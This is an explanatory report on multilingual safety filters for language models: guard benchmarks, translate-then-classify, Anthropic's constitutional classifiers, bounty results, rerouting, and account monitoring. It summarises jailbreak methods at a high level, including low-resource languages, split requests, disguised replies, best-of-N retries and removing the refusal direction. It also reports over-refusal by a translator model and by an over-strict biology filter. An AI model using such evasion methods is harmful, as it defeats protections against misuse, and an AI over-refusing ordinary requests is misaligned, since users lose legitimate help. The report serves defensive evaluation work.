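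Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, supports English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a guard that covers 17 languages: those eight plus Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian and Swedish. About three-quarters of its 1.91 million training examples were machine translations of an English safety dataset, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots.

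The table compares the larger Qwen-based version of PolyGuard with Llama Guard 3. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a guard misses harmful text or flags harmless text.

| Test | PolyGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, PolyGuard's own benchmark | 87.1 | 68.0 |
| Harmful replies, PolyGuard's own benchmark | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| MultiJail, English | 93.9 | 79.9 |
| MultiJail, other languages | 86.4 | 78.1 |
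| XSafety, English | 72.1 | 60.8 |
| XSafety, other languages | 35.3 | 25.7 |

PolyGuard did better on all six, but its XSafety score outside English was still only half its English score. None of its 17 training languages is as scarce online as Zulu or Hmong. The combined scores could also hide a poor result in MultiJail's Swahili or Javanese, which are not among the 17.

A panel of AI systems labelled the English examples, and Kumar and colleagues copied those labels to the translations. When people checked a sample, their majority verdicts on the translations nearly always matched their verdicts on the English originals. But individual annotators agreed only moderately about what was harmful (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Disagreement about harm therefore seems to be a bigger source of error in these languages than translation.

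Lemofouet and colleagues describe several guards that rely less on translated English:

| Guard | Coverage | Approach | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard | Nine languages, including Hindi and Thai | 386,000 examples adapted to local cultures, with checks by native speakers | Better on non-English tests than models trained on translated English data |
| SEALGuard | Nine languages, for use in Southeast Asia | Local and translated prompts from a set of 266,000 | Defence success rate 48% higher than Llama Guard's |
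| MrGuard | Eight languages, some of them low-resource | Synthetic data; writes out its reasoning before the verdict | Average F1 more than 15% higher; held up against code-switching |

These results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the guards. Part of SEALGuard's advantage is unsurprising because Thai is the only Southeast Asian language on Llama Guard's list. Another guard, LionGuard 2, got worse at moderating text from Singapore when its developers added crudely translated training data.

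A filter's weakness in a language matters most where the main model handles that language better than the filter does. If the main model can process a request in Guarani but the filter can't, the attacker may get a useful answer that the filter doesn't flag as harmful. The attacker gets nonsense if the main model can't process the request either.

### Translating before classifying

An operator can translate each message into English and run an English classifier on it, which avoids training a guard for every language. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared this method with classifying the original text, using human-labeled toxic and harmless messages in 17 languages.

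Translating text into English before classifying it generally worked better when no classifier had been trained on similar text in the original language, which is the usual situation. In that case, the best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best classifier of the original text in 13 of 16 languages. When such a classifier existed, translation did better in only three of seven languages. The first comparison slightly favours translation, because the researchers could pick the best of many combinations after seeing the results. When they used the same classifier for both methods, translation still did better in 12 of the 16 languages.

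Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text online, and less as translation quality fell. The method is therefore weakest in the languages that lack a guard of their own and most need a substitute. Ordinary classifiers usually performed better than LLM judges on translated text, doing so in six of seven low-resource languages.

A language model used as the translator can refuse to translate toxic text, as Llama 3.1 8B did. After the researchers fine-tuned it for translation, people found no refusals in the samples they checked, but the fine-tuning sometimes made detection less accurate in low-resource languages. Instead of fine-tuning, an operator could send a message for a second check whenever the model refuses to translate it.

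Other failures are harder to fix. Some slurs have no English equivalent, and people who write abusive messages often mix languages or change spellings. A wrong translation can also hide the danger completely. If a filter's translator made MultiJail's hot-wiring mistake when translating into English, the filter would pass a question about warming up a car while the main model answered the original question about hot-wiring.

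These tests used abusive comments rather than jailbreaks, and a request for help with a crime can be polite. The results support using translation to cover more languages, but they don't measure how well it would stop the attacks in earlier sections. An operator could classify both the original message and its translation, and block the message if either looks harmful. This would catch more attacks, but if each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, the two together could flag nearly 2%.

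### Training filters from written rules

Anthropic has published unusually long tests of its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained from a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The team then translates, paraphrases and rewrites these in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms.

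One classifier checks the input. Another updates a score for the reply after every token and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold. Users can start reading immediately, but a long harmless answer will be cut off if its score passes the threshold at any token.

For the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most or all of the forbidden questions on a subject, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

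The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. It failed more often on some questions than on others, with the hardest answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Many of the better reports exploited the grading by turning the question into a harmless one or by producing very long answers that collected points. The successful methods did not include many-shot attacks.

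On a replayed sample of the testers' prompts, the attack success rate was 14% with the model's own safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

Anthropic then built a more practical version. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same research, also reports a public challenge in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four people eventually did, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

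The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in normal use.

### A cheaper filter with two stages

Separate input and output classifiers each check only half of the exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the request. These methods also made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Since the loss varied so much between methods, another method might well reduce the model's capability less.

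The team replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. They then added a first stage that uses less compute, checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

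In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the main model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It averages its score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token does not trigger it. On real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's score decided the outcome.

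The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks found | Added computation (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
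| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computation, using about 1% as much as Claude Opus 4 by Anthropic's figures. It is less certain that the system is more robust. At the exchange classifier's rate, we would expect 1.75 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and testers would find one or none about 48% of the time by luck. Even at the first design's rate, they would do so about 12% of the time. The final system also faced an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, much less than the public challenge. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

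Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but this compares it with the 0.38% increase measured for the 2025 system. The drop is about 31% when compared with the first design in the table.

If two filters each miss 5% of harmful replies, only 0.25% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but the second filter adds nothing when they miss the same replies. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other, so averaging the probe with a classifier worked better than averaging two classifiers.

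Neither paper gives its main results by language, although the training data for both includes translations. The probe may be a particular weakness. If it performs poorly in a language, as the Minionese probes did in Yoruba and Zulu, many harmful exchanges in that language will never reach the second stage, no matter how good its classifier is. A company could check this by sending a random sample of traffic in low-resource languages straight to the second stage.

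### Where blocked requests go

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

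Rerouting makes false alarms less disruptive to users, so a company can set its filters more strictly. It also limits what an attacker gains. Anthropic found that with rerouting on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. The weaker model has its own safeguards, but an attacker who sets off the first filter still gets a second chance with it.

At launch, the filters were so strict that they caught almost all questions about biology, including those about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to specify the allowed harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut rerouted biology requests by about 85%. The filter still catches virology, toxicology and drug design, so Fable remains unsuitable for much professional research.

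Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the current rules, which also apply to Fable 5.2. Opus 5 answers blocked requests about biology, chemistry and the development of advanced AI models, while Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive cybersecurity. Neither answers attempts to extract the Fable model's hidden reasoning. The filters check everything the Fable model reads, including files and search results. Developers who build on the Fable model must set up rerouting themselves, or a blocked request ends.

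These filters cover a few subjects where the company fears catastrophic misuse. For a request in Swahili about fraud or stalking, the main protection is still the model's own training.

### Choosing languages to test

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, suggests choosing languages by risk. It suggests that developers consider how many people speak a language, how much text exists in it, where hostile groups operate, and how likely attackers are to exploit weak coverage. It also suggests including different language families and scripts.

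The brief proposes three tiers, with the full set of tests for priority languages, basic tests for a second group, and a minimum safety check and targeted research for low-resource languages. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages than this, because an attacker can use a language that hardly any customers speak. GPT-4's results in Zulu and Hmong support this.

Developers should also test the model and the finished product separately, because a test of the product alone doesn't show whether the model or the filter needs work. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests in one language, and the filter stops 90% of them. In another language, the model gives harmful answers to only 2% of requests, but the filter stops none. Harmful answers reach the user 2% of the time in both languages, but the first needs better safety training and the second needs a better filter.

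The brief recommends native speakers for adversarial testing, separate checks of the LLM judge in each language, and results broken down by language and type of harm. It doesn't name the languages for each tier or say how many requests to test. A practical approach would be to use cheap machine translations to screen every language the model can write, then pay native speakers to test the languages in which the model is competent and the filter rarely flags requests.

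### Limits, monitoring and response

A company can slow repeated attacks by capping the number of requests per hour or making each one more expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that Fable's filters block before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It does this only for the filters with the fewest false alarms, because honest users also pay when a filter blocks their requests by mistake.

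Suspending accounts can be more effective than a simple cap, because failed attempts leave evidence. In the opening example with random misses, the filter blocks 99 harmful answers for every one that gets through. If the company suspends an account after five blocked answers, the chance that the account gets a harmful answer before then is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. An attacker would then need about 14 accounts for an even chance of success, whereas without suspensions about 700 attempts from one account would be enough.

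False alarms limit how strict this rule can be. If a filter flags 0.05% of harmless requests, a customer who sends 10,000 of them can expect five flags. The company would have to adjust for how much each customer uses the service, or have people review the cases. Monitoring also misses harmful requests that the filter doesn't detect. If the filter can't detect harm in Yoruba, it won't block those requests or raise an alarm, even if the same user sends hundreds of them.

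Stored records can reveal some of what the filters miss at first. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. To limit the loss of privacy, the company logs every time a person views the data.

The company can also repair a filter after someone reports a weakness. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from discussing. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Whether that is enough depends partly on whether the remaining misses are random. Anthropic also says that answers that still get through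 lack the detail an attacker needs, and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It is based on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much human effort it needs and how easily others could find the method. A jailbreak that needs many retries gets a lower score, which makes sense when a person has to write each attempt. But a best-of-N attack automates the attempts, so even thousands of retries may take very little human effort. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it had found no jailbreak of critical severity in the model.

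All these defences depend on the company running the model itself. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the guard or an account that could be suspended, and can make as many attempts as their hardware allows. Retraining the filter doesn't affect users who never installed it, and the developer can't withdraw copies that people already have. Only the safeguards in the weights remain, and users can remove those too, for instance by deleting the refusal direction.
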